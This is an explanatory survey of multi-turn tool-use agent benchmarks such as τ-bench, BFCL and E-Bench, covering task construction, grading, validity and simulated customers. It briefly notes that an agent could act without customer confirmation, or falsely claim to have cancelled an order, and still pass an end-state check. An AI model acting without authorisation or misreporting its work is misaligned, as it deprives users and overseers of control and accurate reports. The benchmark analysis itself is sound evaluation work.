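# What multi-turn tool-use and agent benchmarks measure, and what they leave out

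## What a multi-turn tool-use benchmark is

A multi-turn tool-use benchmark tests AI systems that work by operating software. It consists of a set of tasks, a simulated workplace (such as a shop's order database) and a grading method, usually a short program. The system being tested is a language agent, which is a language model run in a loop where it can call software tools, read the results and act again.

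Most earlier tests of language models pose a question and compare the reply with an answer key. In tests of agents, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes them, the agent may reason, write code and run commands over many rounds before the grader compares the outcome with a correct one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that deployment decisions, safety certificates and claims of legal compliance all depend on benchmark scores.

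### One episode from start to finish

The best-known tests of this kind come from Sierra, a company that builds conversational agents for businesses. Its τ-bench (the name stands for tool, agent and user) appeared in June 2024. The paper, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), prints one of the tasks in full. A customer named Mei Davis has received an order from an online shop. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She would then choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts.

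Mei is played by a language model, called a user simulator, which follows instructions that the agent never sees. In one possible run, Mei writes that she would like to return the bottle and exchange the other two items. The agent looks up her order, then the prices of cheaper beds and chairs. It tells her that the rules permit either the return or the exchange, but not both, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Mei chooses the return and confirms it, the agent files it with the refund going to her credit card, and she says goodbye.

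Each lookup is a tool call, and so is the filing of the return. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a function, with the function's name and its arguments (here the order number, the item number and the payment method). One tool call is one step. A turn is one exchange of messages with the user, and it may include many steps, since the agent can look up a dozen chairs before it writes back to Mei. An episode runs from her first message to her goodbye, and the trajectory is its full record, with every message, call and result. The domain policy is the shop's written rules on returns and exchanges, which the agent has from the start in this task.

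When the episode ends, a program runs a state check, which compares the shop's database with the gold state, the final state that the task's author marked as correct. To pass Mei's task, the agent must have filed the return of the bottle and changed nothing else, and its messages must include both 54.04 and 41.64. The grade doesn't depend on how the agent phrased its messages or how many products it looked up.

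The harness is the code around the model. It supplies the prompt, the tools, the limits and the loop, and it can change a score by a fair amount. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) added a single instruction to the prompts of three models, telling them not to answer or give up before trying the available tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.579 to 0.645, and that of Google's small gemma-4-E4B rose from 0.588 to 0.621. The third model, from Mistral, also improved, but not by a statistically significant margin. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and some benchmarks report it that way. For example, Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests command-line work, publishes its results for pairs of agent and model.

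### The families of tests

Some tests of tool use don't involve someone like Mei. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field moved from checking whether one function call is correct to checking whether an agent can reach a goal in an environment that its own actions change. A useful way to sort the tests is by what the agent acts on and what the grader looks at.

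In the simplest benchmarks, the model reads a request and a list of functions and writes the call it would make. The call is never executed, and the grader only checks whether it matches an accepted one. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* does this by parsing the call into a syntax tree, the structure that a compiler builds from code. This method scales easily to thousands of functions. The weakness of this whole group, as Yao and colleagues observe, is that the user provides all the required information in one opening instruction. A model can also score well and still be very bad at responding to error messages, because it never receives any during the test.

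Stateful tool simulations run the agent's calls. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard is one example. Its simulated domains include file systems, vehicle controls, trading and travel booking, and its grader checks both the resulting state and the path to it (LLM Stats, *BFCL-v3*). *ToolSandbox* (2024) has 1,032 test cases, 34 tools and an average of 3.8 tool calls per case. It defines milestones, which are events that must happen during the episode (the agent searches the contacts before it sends the message), and minefields, which are events that must not. Microsoft's newer ThinkingBox checks the records the agent leaves in the backend, then tests whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*).

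The τ-bench family combines tool use with conversation. The agent has to get the facts from a simulated customer, follow a domain policy and sometimes refuse requests. The grader mostly checks the database afterwards.

Many tests have no customer and give the agent a larger environment to work in. WebArena uses self-hosted websites, and OSWorld uses desktop environments. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes their grading as execution-based, meaning the grader checks whether the result functions correctly. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-bench gives the agent a real GitHub issue and the repository it came from, then runs tests on the agent's fix. These tests are more multi-step than multi-turn, since the agent typically gets its whole assignment at the start and may then make many tool calls without hearing from anyone.

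ShellBench, a recent addition to this group, compares harnesses as well as models. Koc (2026) presented it in November on behalf of OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. Its 100 tasks come as short requests in realistically messy workspaces of emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents on the leading models fail to fully complete about four in ten of the tasks.

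Finally, some tests grade a professional deliverable, a finished piece of work that a client or employer would accept. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations and requires deliverables such as documents and spreadsheets. Experts then compare each one with a human professional's version (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*). These tests need different graders because there is no gold state for something like a good risk assessment.

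### How the τ-bench family grew

Each release in the family removed a simplification from the one before. In the original τ-bench, the simulated customer could only talk, and only the agent could change anything. Sierra called this a key limitation a year later in its announcement, Sierra's *τ²-bench*, because in technical support the agent can reset something on the company's side, but only the customer can restart the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a telecom domain with dual control, in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a mock phone and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Both releases still gave the agent its policy at the start. In the banking domain that τ³-bench added in March 2026, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent must search some 700 interlinked documents for the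 rules and even for some of its tools. The same release extended the tests from text to live speech, for which *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates callers' accents, background noise and interruptions. It also corrected tasks in the older domains, many of them after outside audits, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*.

| Part of the family | First release | Tasks | Described by |
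|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | June 2024 | 115 | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline | June 2024 | 50 | Yao and colleagues |
| Telecom | June 2025 | 114, sampled from 2,285 | Barres and colleagues |
| Banking | March 2026 | 97 | Shi and colleagues |
| Voice | March 2026 | 278 | Ray and colleagues |

Because of those corrections, airline scores from 2024 and late 2026 come from slightly different tests, so a careful report gives the version. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which builds on the banking domain, names version 1.0.1, for example. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page marks the airline, retail and telecom tests as saturated, meaning the best models now score too near the ceiling for the tests to separate them. Banking had more room for improvement, with a top score of 25.5% at release and 37.4% by mid-May 2026, as Barres reported on a personal news page.

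### Construct, task and outcome validity

Three terms recur in arguments about whether to trust such numbers. The broadest is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl formalised it (as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts) and where testers had to find stand-ins for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Suppose a benchmark is called "customer-service skill", but every simulated customer in it gives a correct order number and one clear request in the opening message. An agent could pass 95% of the tasks and still fail with a customer who misremembers what she bought. The benchmark would then have poor construct validity even if every grade were correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025)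 reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

The other two terms come from Zhu and colleagues and concern how the test works. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. A hotel-booking task meant to test whether an agent compares cancellation terms lacks task validity if the right hotel is always listed first, because an agent can pass by booking the first entry without reading any terms. The task also lacks validity if a bug makes the booking tool reject all dates in February, because a capable agent will then fail.

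Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. A grader that checks whether a refund exists but not its amount lacks outcome validity, because it would pass an agent that refunded $900 instead of $90.

Such flaws are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Fixing these problems would not guarantee construct validity. The benchmark with the obliging customers could have flawless tasks and a flawless grader and still test less than its name suggests.

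### Three claims that people rest on a score

When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, it passed about 61% of the retail tasks. A reader might conclude that the agent did these tasks, that it has some ability, or that it can do some job. Hua and colleagues, following the validity theorist Kane, treat reaching a conclusion about work from a performance as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. On this view, each of the three conclusions needs more evidence than the one before it.

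The most modest claim is that the agent did these tasks. Supporting it requires a grader with outcome validity and a statement of the model, harness, user simulator and version. Even then, the claim is not fully secure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might break the shop's policy by filing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and still pass because the database ends up exactly as it should be.

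Saying that an agent has an ability, such as following a company's rules while dealing with its customers, also makes a claim about tasks outside the test. The claim requires task validity, and the tasks must also cover the whole ability. Caban calls this content validity and warns that a test of tool use may sample only the behaviour that is easiest to score automatically. The τ-bench family's retail, airline and telecom tests are saturated, but this doesn't show that leading models have mastered rule-following. When the banking domain launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on only about 25% of tasks. Supplying exactly the right documents raised success to just 40%, so search can't have been the only difficulty. Much of the difficulty must have come from applying more complicated rules or carrying out longer sequences of actions, and the older domains had apparently tested an easier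 version of the same skill.

A pass rate alone is far from enough to show that an agent can do a job. That would also require what Caban calls predictive validity, meaning that the score predicts performance in real deployment. A job also includes work that a benchmark episode leaves out. Hua and colleagues note that SWE-bench ends before code review and deployment. The retail domain covers cancellations, changes, returns, exchanges and requests for information, one customer at a time. A clerk at a real help desk might also notice that the same customer has reported three lost parcels this month, or that every office chair from one supplier is coming back with a broken arm. Testing whether a retail score predicts how an agent would do at that desk would require comparing the score with results from the desk.

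## Building the environment, the rules and the tasks

Testing an agent requires an environment for it to work in. A customer-service benchmark, for example, needs a database, tools that read and change it, a domain policy, and tasks whose correct result the author knows in advance. How the author designs these parts limits what a score can mean, because an agent can't show a skill that no task calls for.

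### Designing a shop by hand

Yao and colleagues built each τ-bench domain in three stages. They first designed the database layout, tools and policy by hand, keeping them as simple as they could so that they would stay consistent with one another. The retail domain still has three databases (users, products and orders), seven tools that change data and eight that don't. Some of its rules exist partly to make the tasks easier to write. For example, a customer can exchange an item only for another version of the same product, such as a steel bottle for a glass one.

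For every rule, the builder decides whether the tools enforce it or the agent has to remember it. The shop's exchange tool returns an error if the order hasn't arrived yet, if the new item is out of stock, or if a gift card can't cover the price difference, so an agent that forgets one of these rules is reminded. But the code doesn't check that the customer agreed to the exchange. In the airline environment, the agent has to check more for itself. For example, the agent's policy includes a warning that the cancellation tool doesn't check whether a fare allows cancellation. Leaving a rule out of the code makes the benchmark a stricter test of rule-following.

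It also matters whether an agent could have guessed the rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail rules are mostly common sense, so passing a retail task is weak evidence that an agent has read them. The airline's baggage allowances, which vary by membership tier and cabin, are much harder to guess.

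In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote code to fill the databases with entries modelled on an example, and the researchers fixed the remaining bugs. The code for customers combines 30 first names with 30 surnames and picks one of 20 American cities with a matching postcode. The finished shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The code draws each customer independently, so families sharing an address or runs of complaints about one supplier appear only by chance. Generating 10,000 customers this way would have taken little extra work but wouldn't have made the shop more lifelike.

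Writing the tasks, the third stage, took the most care. The author writes instructions for the simulated customer, lets an agent attempt the task, reads the trajectory and rewrites anything ambiguous, repeating this until only one final state seems possible. For example, if the instructions don't mention a payment method, the customer may choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, so the runs end with different databases. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, then inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved, since these could be either hard or broken. To save effort, they copied and corrected the agent's actions instead of writing each gold state from scratch. They concede that tuning the instructions with one model may have introduced some bias. An ambiguity that never affected GPT-4-turbo could easily have gone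 unnoticed.

### The Mei Davis task, piece by piece

In one task produced by this rewriting, Mei Davis wants to return a bottle and exchange a bed and a chair. Nearly every part of her hidden instruction prevents a particular failure.

| Part of the instruction | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Her name and postcode | The agent couldn't confirm her identity, which the policy requires even if she gives a customer number |
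| She should mention the return and the exchange together | She might ask for the exchange first, and the agent might file it before hearing about the return |
| If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money | The return and the exchange would both be acceptable, so there would be two possible final states |
| She wants to know both amounts | The agent could skip the price comparison and guess |

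The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief, which affects how she writes but not what she wants.

The other half of the task is the answer, which neither Mei nor the agent sees. It permits one write action, a call that changes the database. That action is returning the bottle, item 2366567022, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The answer also lists the two required figures. The first, 54.04, is the price of the bottle. To find the second, 41.64, the agent has to look up the versions of the bed and the chair, ignore any that are out of stock, and subtract the cheapest prices from what Mei paid. These steps don't change the database, so if the answer didn't list the figures, an agent that guessed "return" would pass.

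The instruction doesn't say where the refund should go. Under the shop's policy, it can go to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has, so the task has a single outcome only if Mei has no gift card on her profile. Changing the price of one chair so that the exchange saved $60 would also change the correct action from the return to the exchange. Anyone who edits the database of a hand-built benchmark has to recheck the tasks that depend on it.

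### Generating tasks from parts

For the telecom domain of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues wrote small atomic problems, such as a phone stuck in airplane mode, and used a program to combine them. Each atomic problem consists of three kinds of function. Initialization functions create the fault, solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, and assertion functions test whether the final state is acceptable.

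The researchers sorted the problems into 15 groups, putting alternatives and problems that can't occur together in the same group. To make a composite task, the program takes at most one problem from each group and joins their functions together. If the groups contain n₁, n₂, …, nₘ problems, the number of possible non-empty combinations is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (nₘ + 1) − 1.

The "+ 1" counts the option of taking no problem from a group, and the final "− 1" removes the case with no problems. Three groups with one, two and three problems give 2 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 23 combinations.

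One of the simplest composite tasks combines two faults. The customer, John Smith, reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. To set this up, one initialization function turns on airplane mode and another unseats the SIM card. The solution functions are to toggle airplane mode and to reseat the card. A single assertion function checks that the phone is connected. A builder can verify the task by running these functions in order, without involving a language model:

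| Moment | Airplane mode | SIM card | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both initialization functions | On | Unseated | No |
| After the first solution function | Off | Unseated | No |
| After the second solution function | Off | Seated | Yes |

The last row proves that the task is solvable. The generator also checks that a task stays unsolved until every solution function has run, as the middle row shows. If an author added a fault that is fixed by restarting the phone, and restarting also turned off airplane mode, a task combining that fault with airplane mode could be solved with one repair. This check would expose the flaw.

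The program produced 2,285 tasks for three kinds of complaint: no service, faulty mobile data and faulty picture messages. Barres and colleagues then sampled 114 to balance the types of complaint and the number of faults, which ranges from two to nine. Longer tasks were harder, and the success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the two models they examined most closely, fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

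In τ-bench's shop, the rules came first and the tasks had to fit them. In telecom, language models drafted the agent's policy after the tasks and their solutions existed, and people then refined everything together. The policy is therefore unlikely to leave out a procedure that a task needs. But this order also gives the agent a troubleshooting guide written for the faults in the test, which a real support desk can't count on having.

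Benchmark designers can also combine whole services. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) has 11 domains, including flights, hotels, restaurants and kayak rental, and combines them into 14 more in which a request involves several services. These tasks become harder because the agent has to carry facts from one service to another, whereas a telecom task becomes harder when a single phone has more faults.

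### Deriving 698 documents from one specification

τ-Banking, the banking domain of τ³-bench, hides its rules in a large collection of documents. Language models can write plausible bank documents by the hundred, but if each is written separately, two of them will sooner or later give different fees for the same account. Shi and colleagues avoided this by first producing a structured specification. Models generated product categories, then products and procedures within each category, then variables such as annual fees and cashback rates, each with a definite value. Only then did they turn the data into prose. A model proposed document titles, assigned some of the variables to each title, and wrote an article around them. The researchers used four different models so that the documents would vary in style.

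The specification also makes it easier to write tasks with one answer. A task writer can choose constraints and use a program to check which products satisfy them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a savings account that pays less than 3% interest, offers early direct deposit and charges no overdraft fees. Only one account should meet all three conditions. If a later task needs a new fee or rule, the writer changes the specification and regenerates only the affected documents. The final collection has 698 documents and about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

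On average, a task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent needs so many documents mainly because it has to rule out alternatives, which it can't do without reading about them. One customer, Yumi Tanaka, runs a small design studio and wants one business checking account and one business savings account. She gradually reveals requirements such as large mobile deposits, no overdraft fees and same-day transfers. The agent has to compare eight checking accounts and seven savings accounts. Three of each remain, and the agent then has to break the ties using four promotion notices, some of which have expired.

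Many of the bank's tools are hidden, which adds to the number of tool calls. The agent finds a tool's name in a document, unlocks the tool with one call and uses it with another. When Yuki Nakamura asks to close a credit card because of its annual fee, the correct sequence has 15 calls. The agent must check for disputes and replacement cards, pay off a $75 balance, look for earlier attempts to close the card, record the reason and finally waive the fee. Seven of the 15 calls only unlock tools. If the average of 9.5 counts calls in the same way, it overstates how much banking the agent does. But unlocking prevents an agent that never found the right document from getting through by guessing an obvious tool name.

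Two reviewers who hadn't helped create the tasks checked each one by working through at least one correct solution by hand, using only the listed documents. Shi and colleagues also ran agents with no access to the documents. These agents passed only about 2% of the tasks, mostly because two of the 97 tasks test whether an agent avoids inventing information. Any builder can run a check like this with little effort, and it supports task validity by showing that agents can't pass many of the tasks without the knowledge the benchmark is supposed to require.

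### Letting a model write the whole benchmark

In τ-Banking, people still put the tasks together with help from models. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) automated much more of the process. It has 323 tasks in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent: the game *Honor of Kings*, QQ Music and Tencent Meeting.

They filled the databases in order of dependency. Because an album has to belong to an artist and a song to an album, a model created the artists first, then the albums, then the songs, and later the playlists' contents. The database rejected any entry that referred to something nonexistent, and scripts then repaired subtler errors such as impossible dates and wrong totals. All the tasks share the resulting 76,317 rows, so an agent can look up a song's album, then its artist, and continue to find entries even if no task needs them.

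Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then wrote the tasks using a temporary copy of the database. It could search everything and run code. It explored the data, chose a goal, made the changes itself and described them as a user's request, while the system recorded which rows had changed. The request must not reveal what the model found by searching. A user might ask to add the unavailable songs among their favourites to a playlist, without saying how many there are or which ones. The agent under test has to find them all using only the product's ordinary tools.

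Three models then attempted each task with the same privileged access, and Zheng and colleagues kept the task if at least two reproduced the recorded changes. This check is weaker than it sounds because Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the three validators, so if it agreed with its own earlier work, a task needed the support of only one other model. The check also can't catch a request that models consistently interpret differently from people.

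The researchers initially did not let the agents run code, then measured how much harder this made the tasks. When they allowed it, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, and the average number of tool calls across 11 models fell from about 60 to 16. Part of the original difficulty therefore came from making repeated tool calls one at a time, which a short program could do in a loop. Whether the test should include that difficulty depends on whether agents in real use would be able to run code.

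### Changing one thing in an existing task

The multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard gets more out of a small hand-made set by altering it. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes a set of 200 human-curated sequences, typically with three to ten turns. There are three altered versions, and the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists 200 tasks for each of these as well. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes what changes:

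- In the missing-parameter version, the request lacks a detail that the tool needs, and the agent has to notice and ask for it.
- In the missing-function version, none of the available tools can do what the user wants.
- In the long-context version, the agent has to work through a much larger amount of information.

The altered versions test restraint and attention as well as competence. An agent that always makes the most plausible call will do fairly well on the base set, but in the missing-function set that call is a mistake. Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, a page that collects published scores, lists Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct at 47% on the base set, 45.5% with long context, 28% with missing parameters and 14% with missing functions. AgenticQwen-30B-A3B scored 60% on the base set and 52% with missing functions, but only 29% with missing parameters. Averaging the four scores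 would hide the two models' different weaknesses.

Winata and colleagues note in their comparison of tests that this benchmark, unlike the τ-bench family, has no simulated customer. This makes it easier to change one thing at a time, but the user can't react to an unexpected question as a simulated customer can.

### Weighing the choices

Hand-written tasks are slow to make, but an author can design each one around a mistake that a real clerk might make. In one retail task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi asks about exchanging "a couple of items", and an agent that immediately exchanges one of them uses up the order's only exchange. A program that builds tasks by combining faults won't produce a trap like that unless someone has included it in the parts. But every telecom task, generated this way, comes with a proof that it can be solved, and the builder can set the difficulty by choosing the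 number of faults.

The 2,285 telecom tasks are less varied than their number suggests. They all come from the same 15 groups of problems, so an agent that can't deal with SIM cards will fail a great many of them for one reason. Running all of them would measure performance on those problems more precisely but would cover no new ones. A better reason than cost for using only 114 is to balance short and long tasks. There are generally more ways to combine five faults than two, so the full set would probably contain few short tasks. Cost doesn't seem to be a strong reason, because an episode with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer cost about 14.5 cents on average across the τ²-bench domains, and one run of the full set would therefore have cost roughly $330.

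In a small task set, one faulty task can reverse the order of two models with close scores. τ-bench's airline domain has 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points. Yao and colleagues chose quality over quantity and ran each task several times. Repeated runs measure how consistent an agent is on those 50 tasks, but not how well it would do on other tasks.

In all the databases described so far, each attempt starts from the same copy. The time is fixed too. For the airline it is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, because the right to cancel within 24 hours of booking would otherwise expire between one test and the next. The alternative is to connect agents to live services, which have real quirks and real data. Zheng and colleagues object that live services are hard to reset and change over time, which makes results difficult to reproduce. This objection seems decisive for tasks that change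 something, because if an agent books the last seat on a real flight, the next agent faces a different task.

Frozen environments can still contain real information. T1-Bench uses cities, neighbourhoods and attractions from Wikipedia, and invented data for the rest. A model may already know public facts and never look them up. T1-Bench therefore requires the agent to reproduce all the reference tool calls and their results, but an agent that makes the same booking through other sensible calls may then fail. Invented data, such as prices in a fictional shop, avoids this problem because a model can't already know it.

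That protection lasts only while the benchmark stays out of training data. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* reports training on 100 of Berkeley's base tasks and using the other 100 for validation. Zheng and colleagues keep E-Bench's environments and tasks private to prevent such training. But this also keeps outsiders from checking for faulty tasks, and those checks matter more than usual when a model wrote the tasks.

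Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, argue that systems like τ-bench's take a lot of work to build and revise. They replace the coded database with language models that simulate the environment, though their scenarios still specify the user's goal, the relevant facts and the expected final state. Simulation should make new scenarios much quicker to write, but it gives up coded tools' guarantee that the same call on the same data always has the same effect.

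### What a single correct ending allows and excludes

τ-bench and E-Bench accept only one final state for each task, so grading takes very little work because nobody has to read the conversation. Grading is also objective, in that two laboratories grading the same episode will get the same result.

To give each task a single correct final state, benchmark designers have to remove discretion from the work. The retail policy forbids the agent from giving "subjective recommendations", so it can't tell a customer which office chair is nicest. The airline policy sets compensation for a cancelled flight at exactly $100 per passenger, and only for eligible customers who complain and ask for it. A human employee might offer more to a family stranded overnight, but allowing that would make several final states defensible.

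The customers also have to be unusually decisive. Yusuf Rossi wants a clicky, full-size keyboard with a coloured backlight, and already knows he'd give up the backlight if the shop has no such model. Sophia Silva, an airline customer, will drop her second passenger if and only if the price exceeds $500. Yumi Tanaka refuses to choose between accounts and demands one recommendation of each kind, which makes the task easier to grade. Real customers often discover what they want during the conversation, and a good clerk helps them. A task built around that kind of help could end in many acceptable ways, so it can't enter the benchmark.

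E-Bench goes further and discards any task that leaves the database unchanged. That removes all requests for information or advice, and every case where the agent should refuse. τ-bench keeps some of these tasks by requiring certain facts in the agent's messages, as with Mei's two figures, but this works only for short, exact facts.

Telecom's assertion functions loosen the requirement by accepting any final state in which the phone works, whatever else has changed. A builder could use the same method for a request with many correct answers, such as "book me any hotel under $200 near the station", provided that a program can test the conditions. Yao and colleagues suggest medical, tax and legal domains for future, more capable agents. A program could check parts of that work, such as whether the agent entered the right figure on a tax form, but not advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, because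 two good lawyers could disagree about the same file.

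## Simulating the user

Most conversational benchmarks use a second language model to play the customer, because hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive. This user simulator is harder to control than the rest of the environment. A database returns the same result for the same call every time, but a language model may phrase a request differently, leave out part of it or end the conversation too early.

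### What the simulator knows

The simulator's prompt combines general rules with a description of one customer. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues tell the model to write one message at a time, to give details only when the agent asks for them, and to treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown. One customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he'll cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The instructions also list what Ivan doesn't know, including the shop's rules on partial cancellation and his own email address.

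The simulator reads the agent's messages but can't see its tool calls, the shop's database or the gold state. If the agent falsely claims to have cancelled an order, the simulator can't check.

When the simulator considers its goal met, it writes a stop marker that ends the conversation. It writes a different marker if the agent transfers it to a human colleague, and another if its instructions don't cover the situation.

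Some randomness in the simulated customer's behaviour is useful. Ivan may give his name and postcode together in one run and only his name in the next, but he wants the same thing both times, so the correct final state doesn't change. Repeated runs therefore test whether an agent can do the task however the customer puts it. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, but they set the models' temperature (which controls how randomly they choose words) to 0, so their customers probably varied less than they could have. Some of the variation consists of mistakes by the customer, which may make an agent fail through no fault of its own.

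### Giving the customer a phone

τ²-bench's telecom domain reduces these mistakes by giving the simulated customer something to look at. When the agent asks John Smith, the customer whose phone has two faults, about his connection, the simulator calls a tool, which reports that airplane mode is on and there is no signal. After he switches airplane mode off, the status bar still shows no signal, so he tells the agent that the problem remains. The simulator doesn't have to imagine what a faulty phone would do, because a program works it out.

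The tools are deliberately limited to returning short messages that a person could read off a screen, and the simulator may use them only when the agent asks, one action at a time. Without these limits, a capable model playing the customer might repair the phone by itself. The agent instead has to guide the customer, which makes the tasks considerably harder.

To measure the simulator's reliability, Barres and colleagues collected conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators reviewed each conversation, checking whether every customer turn followed the general rules and the task's instructions, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

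| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In more than half of the retail errors, the customer broke a conversational rule, which rarely did any harm. In one typical critical error, the customer confirmed a change to an order and wrote the stop marker in the same message, so the conversation ended before the agent could make the change. In all eight telecom errors, the customer also ended the conversation too early, by signalling a transfer before the agent had made it.

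The fall in total errors from 40% to 16% is too large to explain by chance. The fall in critical errors is less certain because it was only from six conversations to three. Critical errors matter more for the score, because if 12% of retail conversations are impossible to complete, even a perfect agent will pass only about 88% of them on a single run.

Better instructions can help too. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of business agents, the simulator initially broke its protocol on 4 of 50 tasks, for instance by approving several things at once. The paper reports no violations after a revised prompt specified the order of the customer's actions and when to hand control back. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, added a step that revises the simulator's messages. Human reviewers found no faults in 97.5% of the resulting dialogues, compared with 82.5% without the step.

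### Putting real people in the customer's place

A simulator that never breaks its instructions may still behave unlike a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people play the customer in τ-bench's retail domain. The participants were in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four tasks by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o, and the usual automatic check graded the result.

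The researchers chose 18 tasks to cover a range of difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, sorted the tasks by how many runs succeeded (from none to all five), and took three tasks from each of the six levels. They then compared success with people and success with the simulator at each level, using a measure they adapted from expected calibration error:

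ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of 0 would mean the simulator predicted the human results perfectly. For example, on tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, which average 25.9.

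Across all six levels, the calibration error for American participants was 15.1 points. The agent's overall success rate was 45.2% with these participants and 50% with the simulator. The overall rates differ by less than the calibration error because success rates with the simulator were too low on some tasks and too high on others.

The results also differed between groups of participants. The US participants included White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

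| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Overall, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. This difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 percentage points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest, although the oldest group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant. A benchmark with one simulated customer can't reveal these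 gaps.

Changing only the simulator also changed the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer model simulated customers better or had already seen the tasks in training.

The study's calibration figures call for some caution. Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. If a task's true success rate is 30%, all five runs will fail about one time in six, and people will then seem to do surprisingly well on it. The study also used only one agent model, from 2024, and tested one domain in English.

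The human participants are also an imperfect ground truth. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and attributed 62.2% of the human failures to the user alone, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. Some of these mistakes are realistic, but a participant pretending to return luggage may forget a detail that its real owner would remember.

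### Other comparisons with people

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 451 human participants with 31 simulators across all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. It used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

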